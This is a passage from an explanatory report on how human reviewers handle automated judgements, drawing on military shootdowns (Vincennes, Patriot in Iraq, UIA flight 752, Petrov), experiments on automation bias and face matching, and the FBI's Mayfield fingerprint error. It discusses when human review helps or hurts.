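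The crew had other chances to catch the mistake. The operator who announced the F-14 had looked at the airline schedule, but flight 655 was 27 minutes late, which may be why he didn't match it to the track. An officer stood up and called out that the track was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and nobody else questioned the F-14 label. On another American warship, USS Sides, two crew members recognised the track as a regular airline flight and said they told their tactical officer, who didn't remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere.

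Rogers also took the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility, although an airliner was unlikely to answer the ship's warnings. The Vincennes had sent them on two distress frequencies, one military and one civil. The standard briefing for arriving ships had said that commercial aircraft wouldn't answer on the military frequency, and investigators thought the pilot, busy with the climb, probably wasn't listening to the civil one.

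Rogers did try to gain time. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away and waited until it was about half that distance. The delay gave the crew more than a minute, but nobody used it to check the altitude.

American officers carried out this investigation of an American ship, and Crowe put most of the blame on Iran. But their data contradicted both the crew's account and Crowe's own first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had said the aircraft was diving and outside its usual air corridor. Flight 655 in fact stayed inside the corridor, a few miles from its centre.

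### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is an American system of radars and launchers that can shoot down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They had no general assignment to shoot at aircraft.

On the night of 22 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. American investigators concluded that the battery had identified the jet as an anti-radiation missile and fired in self-defence, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre on air power. They thought the jet's friend-or-foe transponder, which should have sent a coded reply, was probably not working. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and that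 if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In early April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot after the system classed the jet as a ballistic missile.

The crews accepted the software's wrong answer and had little to check it against. MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot displays its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. An operator who looks at the icon for a missile is therefore looking at the software's answer again. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that friend-or-foe signals performed very poorly in the war, as they had in many exercises. It also described a battery as often "very much alone", connected mainly to its battalion headquarters, and sometimes poorly.

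Training had also prepared the crews to agree with the machine. The board said that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust the software. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had weakened. A Patriot platoon leader quoted by CAPSS said of unrealistic training that "all it trains you to do is just react".

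Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over Iraq in 30 days, and Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, or 0.005% of sorties. But the crews fired only at things the system had classed as threats. They engaged nine ballistic missiles and the two aircraft, so 18% of their targets were friendly, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The police vans in Western Australia had the same gap between errors per face scanned and errors per alert.

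The Patriot crews needed a way to question the software's labels. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a longstanding critic of Patriot, told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. His point about the air force is a good one, but a rule against shooting at aeroplanes would not have saved either jet on its own, because the software had labelled both as missiles.

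Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, its main task. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. Any change that made crews slower to fire at aircraft risked making them slower to fire at missiles too.

### Ukraine International flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and put its air defences on high alert for a counter-attack. It kept Tehran's international airport open. A Ukraine International Airlines jet took off from there at 6:12 am, and a mobile missile unit of the Revolutionary Guard shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard.

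The unit's radar was misaligned. The error was 107 degrees according to Iran's first report, which Binnie describes in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*. A radar can measure a target's position correctly relative to itself and still display it in the wrong part of the sky if the crew has not entered the direction the radar is facing. The airliner was climbing away from the airport to the south-east of the unit, but the operator probably saw something approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

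The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* sets out the last minute, using times from Iran's reports:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:13:56 | The operator detects the aircraft and classifies it as a threat |
| 6:14:19 | He tries to notify a coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
| 6:14:39 | With no reply, he fires the first missile |
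| 6:15:09 | He fires the second |

According to Iran's own timeline, the operator had 43 seconds to decide, including 20 after the failed message, although an Iranian general said he had ten. He then had another half minute before he fired the second missile at the airliner, which was still flying.

Under Iran's existing rules, an operator who couldn't reach the centre and had received no command to fire was not authorised to fire, according to the Iranian report quoted by World of Aviation. This was a sensible default for a unit beside an open airport, but it was only a written rule, and the launcher evidently could fire without anybody's approval.

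A reply could have resolved the question. According to *Command and Control Failures*, part of the Canadian report, the military had cleared the flight for departure, and a civil-military centre had civilian radar and flight information on it. Iran has not explained whether that information could have reached the missile unit.

The Canadian team thought the best chances to catch the error came earlier. Four other airliners had left the airport after the unit, by Iran's account, moved and lost its alignment. Each would probably have appeared to come from the wrong direction. Anyone who compared the radar with the departure times could have seen that something was wrong with the radar, without the pressure of a possible attack.

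Canada lost 55 citizens on the flight and had no access to the operator or his equipment. Its team drew partly on classified information and couldn't confirm that he tried to send the message. The team found no evidence of jamming, and nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he fired without permission. Iran had denied for three days that any missile hit the aircraft, so its account of the operator deserves caution, especially since it puts nearly all the blame on one man.

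### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

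Petrov explained his reasons in interviews years later, telling the Washington Post in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which he knew was new. The operators watching the satellites' images saw no missile, though they couldn't be sure in the conditions that night. Ground radar would have been a separate source, but Petrov had to report before it could detect a missile, which would rise above the radar's horizon only many minutes after launch.

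The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, and most of the details come from Petrov's own recollections, which aren't entirely consistent. In some tellings he thought the chance of a real attack was about even. Popular accounts tend to exaggerate his power. He could pass on a warning or call it false, but he couldn't launch anything, and Russia said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several systems. Nobody knows whether his superiors would have waited for the radar if he had reported a real attack.

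Petrov's best argument that the alarm was false came from his own idea of what an American first strike would look like, not from the computer. Five missiles didn't fit that idea. This was reasonable, but it could have been wrong if the United States had begun with a small attack on command centres. If the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have used up several of the minutes his leaders had left.

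### Accepting a wrong answer, rejecting a right one

The Patriot crews' mistake is a form of automation bias. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example, but its crew had correct measurements rather than advice, and mostly didn't look at them. Petrov also distrusted his machine, but we admire him for it because the machine was wrong.

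A remedy for either mistake can make the other more likely. The Vincennes investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone, so the obvious lesson is to trust the console over the person shouting. A Patriot operator who did that in 2003 would still have fired at the Tornado. But if operators learn from the Tornado to doubt every missile on the screen, some will hesitate over a real one.

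Crews can avoid part of this conflict by trusting measurements more than labels. On the Vincennes, the altitude deserved more trust than the label "F-14" because the altitude was measured and the label was a guess. Patriot's label "missile" was also an inference, and the operators could have tested it against the target's speed and course if they had been trained to. This would not have been enough in Tehran, where the displayed direction, a measurement, was wrong. The crew there needed to check its radar against something known, such as an airliner leaving on schedule.

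Some conflict remains because operators cannot perfectly tell real threats from false ones. Suppose that requiring a person's approval stops 80% of shots at friendly aircraft, but that hesitation also lets 10% of real missiles through. Suppose also that the software wrongly labels one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. The figures are invented, apart from Iraq's 41,000 sorties and nine missiles.

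| Situation | Automatic fire | Fire only with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq in 2003: 9 missiles, 4 aircraft wrongly labelled | No missiles missed, 4 aircraft fired on | About 1 missile missed, about 1 aircraft fired on |
| Massed attack: 90 missiles, 1 aircraft wrongly labelled | No missiles missed, 1 aircraft fired on | 9 missiles missed, probably no aircraft fired on |

In the first row, requiring approval spares three aircraft and lets through one missile. In the second, it spares at most one aircraft and lets through nine missiles, although the operators are just as good. Whether sparing three aircraft justifies letting through even one missile depends on what the missile would hit, and commanders in 2003 also feared chemical warheads.

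### What a designer can choose

#### Automatic fire or approval

The main argument for automatic fire is speed. A ballistic missile travelling at 1,500 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 20 seconds. Flight 655, at about 380 knots, would have needed more than two and a half minutes to cover the same distance. An operator who must approve each shot in a large missile attack will either approve everything, which adds little as a check, or fall behind. The Defense Science Board accepted that defence against heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic design.

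However, it thought the design was a poor match for Iraq and asked for more operator control. When friendly or civilian aircraft share the airspace, most of the objects a radar detects are harmless, so even a rare software error has many opportunities to cause a death. Many aircraft are also slow enough for a crew to make at least one check.

A system could fire automatically at missiles but require human approval to fire at aircraft. But if the software chooses the mode by its own label, it would fire without approval at an aircraft it had wrongly labelled as a missile. It would be safer to permit automatic fire only when the target's measured speed is beyond any aircraft's and a commander has declared that no friendly traffic is in the area. Firing at slower threats such as cruise missiles would still need approval, because they fly at about the speed of an airliner.

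Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute approval is the least reliable safeguard when time is short, because the operator is under stress and knows no more than the system does. He proposes that commanders decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against wrongful shots, and that operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. The second proposal fits Tehran well, since four misplaced airliners were such a sign. The argument against last-minute approval is weaker where the person can know something the system doesn't, as the officer with Tehran's flight data could have.

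#### What happens if nobody answers

Every approval system needs a rule for what to do when no reply comes. If the rule is to hold fire, a broken radio or a dead commander can leave a city undefended, but if the rule is to fire, either can cause an airliner to be shot down. Holding fire is the better default beside a working airport, and firing may be better for a warship under missile attack far from any air route.

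Whichever rule the designer chooses, the equipment should enforce it. Iran's launcher could have required a code from the coordination centre before firing. An operator who lost contact with the centre during a real attack would then be unable to fire, so a commander might want to lift the requirement in advance, but only after closing the airspace.

#### A second source that takes seconds to read

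A crew with one minute to decide needs a source that answers one question at a glance. The large screens on the Vincennes could show the label "F-14" but not the aircraft's altitude in real time. The investigators recommended adding altitude, and Crowe suggested showing the word "ascending" or "descending". Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

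Crowe also wanted the captain's air-warfare advisers to confirm or deny important reports, particularly those that came just before firing. They could check a reported descent with one look at a console. Checking an aircraft against an airline schedule takes longer and goes wrong when a flight is late. A live feed of departures would work better, and a phone line to the control tower might be enough if somebody keeps it open.

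#### Rules that give the crew more time

Commanders can often arrange in advance for crews to have more time to decide. After the Vincennes, investigators proposed that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, because crews were unlikely to see an aircraft at that height as a threat. After Iraq, the Defense Science Board asked for safe corridors for returning friendly aircraft. But an attacker can also fly along a corridor, as the Vincennes crew knew.

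Closing the airspace is the most complete measure, and would have kept flight 752 off the operator's radar. Closing Tehran's airport when Iran launched its missiles at about 2 am would have delayed nine departures, including flight 752, and diverted some arrivals.

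## How people judge machine advice in experiments

The Patriot crews accepted a wrong answer from their software and Stanislav Petrov rejected one, but single cases can't show how often people do either. To measure this, researchers give people a task with a known answer, offer them advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they follow it. The results vary widely because participants differ in skill, tasks differ in difficulty, and researchers divide their counts by different totals.

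### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The most direct military evidence comes from Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 US Army officer cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, judging by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten images, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received an opinion, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The opinion was right or wrong at random.

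The main comparison covers rounds with AI advice and easier images, which showed enough detail to determine the right answer. Civilians switched to a wrong answer in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%), and cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%). But the advice was right in about half of these rounds, so it could mislead people only in the other half. In a second analysis, which used only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets.

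These rates still include rounds in which the person had already made the mistake that the AI recommended, and so had no right answer to give up. During practice, the civilians were right 52% of the time, hardly better than chance, and the cadets 77%. The third row of the table is based on the assumption that they did about as well in the test.

| Rounds counted | Civilians misled | Cadets misled |
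|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Only those with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Only those with wrong advice in which the person started out right (rough estimate) | about a third | about a tenth |

The last row comes closest to measuring how often reviewers who have the right answer abandon it, which is what someone designing a check needs to know.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The figure can't support that conclusion. It is again a share of all rounds, and equals about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. People are very unlikely to have rejected good advice that often. The count seems to include everyone who didn't switch, many of whom already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge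 that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The groups may also differ despite the similar percentages, since the cadets made fewer mistakes for the AI to correct.

The gap in following wrong advice is more believable, and it survived the adjustment for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain it, but they didn't test that. The cadets were also more often men, more often studied science or engineering, and had volunteered. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but people's willingness to believe an AI may well have changed in those years.

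The experiment was also far from a real operation. The cadets earned a little course credit for finishing, whatever their score, and typically took 12 minutes, so they had little at stake and little time to get tired. The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice. Participants had no chance to make errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Older cockpit experiments did study pilots' reliance on automatic warnings. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, recounts that pilots trusted systems such as engine-fire detectors too much even when they knew the systems could fail.

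The civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used that survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overconfidence among those who know a little, and sound judgement among those who know a lot.

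The curve shows how often people switched, but not whether they were right to. Horowitz and Kahn interpret a low rate as aversion at one end of the scale and as good judgement at the other, but these data can't be used to distinguish the two. Few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. In the later comparison with the cadets, a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. These results are weak evidence that a course on how AI works would make someone a better reviewer, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

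### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred to the machine much more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, imagined that they were directing drone strikes. They saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. After a robot agreed or disagreed at random, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

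When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Across all rounds with a disagreement, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% and from 65.0% to 41.3%, respectively. There were only two possible answers, so in the first experiment the robot was wrong in the 72.1% of these rounds where the participant had initially been right. Participants would have done better to ignore it, but they couldn't know that because nobody told them how accurate they were.

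The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. The researchers had also reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect. Participants changed 67.9% of the answers disputed by a talking humanoid on the screen and 65.1% of those disputed by a plain machine that displayed text. They changed their answers more often if they thought the robot was intelligent or felt unsure of their own answer.

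Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not model real targeting. But it resembles a bad human check in one respect, which is that participants could not look at the symbol again once it had vanished. They could only weigh a faint memory against a confident voice. The cadets, by contrast, could compare a wing with a guide.

People say they are more sceptical when the advice is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, and none of those advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. But these are participants' own accounts of their decisions, and experiments with faces give some reason to doubt that distrusting an adviser protects people from its influence.

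### Checking faces

Several studies have tested people who match faces for a living, and the older ones had discouraging results. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that Australian passport officers who compared photo cards with the people in front of them accepted 14% of the cards that showed somebody else. The officers did no better than students on a separate set of photographs.

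A second Australian study came closer to the detective's task of picking a face from the results of a database search. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people a passport photograph above eight similar faces that software had chosen from more than a million. Half of the lists contained an older picture of the same person. Participants had 18 seconds to find it or say that it wasn't there.

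| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 7 specialist facial examiners | 69.1% |
| 24 passport staff who review such lists as part of their job | 48.1% |
| 48 students and members of the public | 47.6% |

The review staff had worked at the passport office for an average of eight years, but their individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, with no link to length of service. The examiners picked out the wrong person less often than the others, but when the right person was on the list they were just as likely to say that nobody matched. This pattern is safer in a police search, since a wrong pick can put someone in jail. However, there were only seven examiners, and the study can't show whether training or natural talent made them better.

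Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. According to earlier research summarised in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), they have two advantages on difficult pairs of faces. They are better at telling similar faces apart, which psychologists call sensitivity, and they have a higher threshold, meaning they require a closer resemblance before calling two pictures a match. A reviewer can have one advantage without the other, and one with high sensitivity but a low threshold will still accept too many look-alikes.

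Howard and colleagues found that a machine's answer affects how alike two faces must look before people judge them to be the same person. They gave 376 volunteers twelve pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or from another human. The labels were unrelated to the truth. Volunteers wrongly matched 25% of the pairs of different people when they were labeled "same person", 17% when they were labeled "different people", and 19% when they had no label. The volunteers' ability to tell faces apart hardly changed, so they were apparently still looking at the pictures.

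The volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%), but both influenced them equally. If reviewers of face matches respond the same way, a supervisor's countersignature could sway the next reviewer as much as the software does.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) used a more realistic machine in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 Americans 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The participants answered, saw a simulated program's answer, and answered again. They knew that the program was right 92.3% of the time. They were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% with its help, but would have scored higher by copying its answer every time.

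According to the published counts, participants switched to the program's answer about half the time when they were wrong and it was right, and about two times in five when they were right and it was wrong. They were therefore only slightly more likely to accept a good correction than a bad one, and nearly all the improvement came from the program being right so often. The faces disappeared before the program's verdict appeared, so participants could not look at them again.

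Shorter viewing times made people rely on the program more, but didn't significantly increase the number of its errors they accepted. The program made only two errors at each speed, so this is weak evidence that time pressure doesn't lead people to accept more errors. Difficulty also seems to increase reliance. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the software when masks covered part of the faces.

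### Why people miss rare errors

In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a good modern system is, or half of the face pairs showed different people, whereas hardly any real travellers carry someone else's passport. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an older experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, participants missed about 25% of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were.

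People adjust their threshold for calling a mismatch to what they usually see. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 were mismatches. Software gave a verdict of "match" or "mismatch" that was correct for every pair. Within the first 40 pairs, participants had moved towards answering "match", even when judging a pair without the software's verdict. This is rational in a sense, because someone who expects nine matches in ten will be right more often by leaning that way, but it also makes them more likely to miss the mismatches that a reviewer is there to find.

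Tiredness also makes people miss mismatches. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) cites experiments in which people got considerably worse at spotting them over a single long session.

In practice, errors can be much rarer than one in ten. White and colleagues cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. Their passport staff checked an average of 60 lists a day, so at that rate of fraud a reviewer would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. None of these studies measured how many errors people miss when errors are that rare.

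Buying better software can make the same reviewers worse at catching its errors. Errors become rarer, which makes each one easier to miss. The errors that remain also tend to be hard for people to spot. Mueller and colleagues report earlier evidence that humans and face recognition software struggle with many of the same pairs of faces. Coco's review of the psychological research also found that people monitor a machine less carefully the more reliable it has been.

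A reviewer can also do harm by overturning right answers. Call the machine's error rate *e*, the share of its errors that the reviewer stops *c* (the catch rate), and the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns *o*. The reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*.

The next table applies this to 1,000 cases, using invented rates. The share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches falls from 75% to 50% as the machine improves, and the reviewer overturns 2% of its correct answers in both rows.

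| Machine's errors | Errors the reviewer stops | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 18 | 43 |
| 10 | 5 | about 20 | about 25 |

The same reviewer more than halves the number of errors when the machine is poor, but more than doubles it when the machine is good. The good machine still leaves fewer errors than the poor one, but it would leave even fewer without the reviewer.

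The organisation may still be right to keep the reviewer, because the two kinds of error may do very different amounts of harm. If a reviewer at Mill Street wrongly rejects a match, a robber stays free a little longer, but if she wrongly accepts one, armed officers break down a family's door. Preventing five such raids might well justify delaying 20 arrests. A reviewer who can only delay an action can therefore be useful even if she makes more mistakes than the software. These numbers make it harder to justify a reviewer who can also order an action the software advised against.

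### When people and machines do better together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis (statistical summary) of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. Both results come from the same experiments, so an organisation can truthfully report that software made its staff more accurate even when the software would have been more accurate without them.

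In the meta-analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people did better, but adding a person lowered the score by 0.54 when the AI did better. The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues follows the second pattern.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
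| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Matching faces (Hua and colleagues) | 65.3% | 92.3% | 78.9% |

The same research team ran the bird and hotel tasks with the same design and an equally accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people can tell when to trust themselves if they are good at a task, but not if they are bad at it. The figures are consistent with this hypothesis.

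The experiments differed enormously, and an average over hotel reviews and medical scans can't predict how a particular targeting cell will perform. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine different parts of the task in advance, and their average gain was small and too uncertain to rely on. The collection ends in mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so it probably now outperforms people on more tasks, as it did with the hotel reviews but not with the birds.

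### What predicts a useful reviewer

#### Skill at the task

The reviewer's own skill is the best-supported predictor of how well people use machine advice. The meta-analysis supports this, and Mueller and colleagues found that participants who matched faces well on their own also made better use of the software, closing more of the gap between their score and a perfect one (a moderate correlation of 0.37). How much participants said they trusted AI did not predict how well they used it.

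Job titles and years of service are poor measures of skill. White and colleagues proposed choosing staff by testing them on a simulation of the work, which would cost little. The simulation should use images as poor as the ones reviewers receive, because someone who excels with passport photos may be only average with a dim still from a shop camera.

#### Something to check

The second condition is that the reviewer has a cue they can verify without trusting the machine. The evidence here is less direct, because none of these experiments varied the cue alone. Participants deferred to the machine most often in the drone simulation, where they could no longer see the evidence. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time. When the picture is ambiguous,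 the cue has to come from another source, such as the bank records that cleared Angela Lipps.

#### Knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong

Reviewers also need accurate information about the machine's reliability, but an overall accuracy figure seems to help little. Hua and colleagues told participants the program's exact accuracy, but the participants still overruled it too often when it was right. Mueller and colleagues told participants that the software had been more than 99.9% accurate in tests, but none of the participants matched the software's perfect score.

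Information about the particular case looks more promising. Mueller and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment that showed the software's similarity score, with the threshold marked, instead of just a verdict. Participants were no more accurate overall, but they became less inclined to answer "match" by default, and the software raised their confidence less when a score was close to the threshold. That is an improvement for a reviewer whose job is to stop false matches. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither displaying the AI's confidence nor explaining its advice made a significant difference on average.

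The cadets took the adviser's stated reliability into account. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was said to have been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when it was said to be still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgement, which it would be in ordinary life. In the experiment, however, both advisers were wrong equally often. The cadets were relying on a label, and how far a real label can be trusted depends on the quality of the testing behind it.

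People could also learn a machine's weaknesses by finding out when it was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which builds on the meta-analysis, argues that researchers have neglected this and should design experiments that let people learn and adapt. Feedback is easy to provide in a laboratory, where the experimenters know the answers. But police analysts seldom learn whether a match they rejected was correct, and may learn that they accepted a false match only through a lawsuit years later.

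## Making a second review independent of the first: the Mayfield fingerprint and after

Fingerprint examiners are far better trained than most of the people in those experiments, and at the FBI a second examiner verifies every identification. In 2004 the FBI nevertheless linked a lawyer in Oregon to a terrorist attack in Spain. Three of its examiners and an outside expert wrongly agreed that a fingerprint was his. All four had looked at the same two prints, and everyone after the first examiner knew his conclusion.

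### The fingerprint on the bag

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a stolen van near one of the stations with a plastic bag of detonators inside, and they sent the FBI pictures of the fingerprints on the bag. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reports in *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* that an FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked features on one of the prints and had a computer search files covering more than 47 million people for similar prints.

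A search of the criminal file returned 20 candidates. The fourth on the list was the left index fingerprint of Brandon Mayfield, whose prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager in 1985. Green decided that it matched and, as was usual, didn't compare the remaining candidates. His unit chief, Michael Wieners, looked at the two images on the screen and thought the match looked good. Wieners then asked John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, to verify it. Massey verified the match on 19 March, and FBI agents began watching Mayfield around the clock that afternoon.

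The upper left of the crime print contained details that appeared nowhere in Mayfield's known prints. This gave Wieners "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that the details came from a separate touch. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and also noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult for the time he had. The other didn't believe in the separate touch, but he was also short of time, and he thinks he may have mentioned his concerns in passing. Neither was an official reviewer, so they didn't have to write anything down.

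On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI's laboratory told colleagues it was "absolutely confident", and Wieners flew to Madrid to explain its position. In May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness, someone the authorities can hold because he may have important evidence. Kenneth Moses, an expert appointed by the court, examined the prints and agreed with the FBI. The Spanish police then announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised to Mayfield, who had spent 14 days in custody.

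### Why four examiners agreed

Mayfield's fingerprint resembled Daoud's. Green had charted 15 points of similarity between the crime print and Mayfield's, and other examiners later used ten of the same points to identify Daoud. In *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, the inspector general blamed the size of the database for bringing the two together. As with faces, a search of millions of prints finds the closest look-alikes as well as the right person. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated examiners' errors, said that all but one of the 25 to 30 wrong identifications he had seen began with a computer search. He didn't say what share of all comparisons began that way, so his count doesn't show how much a computer search raises the risk of error.

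The other five points on Green's chart did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurs that Green took for features once he had seen Mayfield's print. The best evidence for this comes from the seven features he had marked for the computer search, before he knew of Mayfield. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them to fit it better, and in four of those five cases his original reading was right. Green told investigators that he always ignored his earlier marks at this stage, so he never had to consider why he had changed them.

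Green and Wieners also explained away too many differences. The inspector general's consultants and other examiners later found 15 differences, as many as the similarities Green had charted. Each explanation, such as a finger slipping or touching the bag twice, was plausible by itself, but together they required an unlikely series of coincidences. The laboratory's rules didn't require examiners to record differences, so Massey had no list of them to consider.

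It is less clear whether Massey would have caught the error if he hadn't known Green's answer. A panel of seven experts convened by the FBI thought this knowledge had "tainted" the later examinations, but the inspector general did not find enough evidence to say so. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes. He had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, however, and he didn't depend on Green for work or promotion. Wieners, though, admitted that his respect for the other two had biased his own look at the prints. The inspector general gave weight to Moses's reaching the same conclusion, because Moses had no reason to please the FBI.

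Moses's agreement shows that the mistake didn't require pressure from colleagues. But he too knew the answer he was checking, and later described how his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The Spanish examiners had also received Green's chart and knew the FBI's conclusion, but they rejected it. This case alone therefore can't settle how much difference a blind review would have made.

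The failure to reconsider in April is easier to judge. Green and Wieners took another look, but they had already committed themselves, and they did not first find out why the Spanish disagreed. By then the laboratory had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. These facts had no bearing on whose finger had touched the bag, but Wieners conceded that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had lacked these connections.

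### What the FBI changed

The inspector general made 18 recommendations in 2006. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) found the FBI's response to 17 of them satisfactory. The FBI was still completing the remaining one, a review of death penalty cases.

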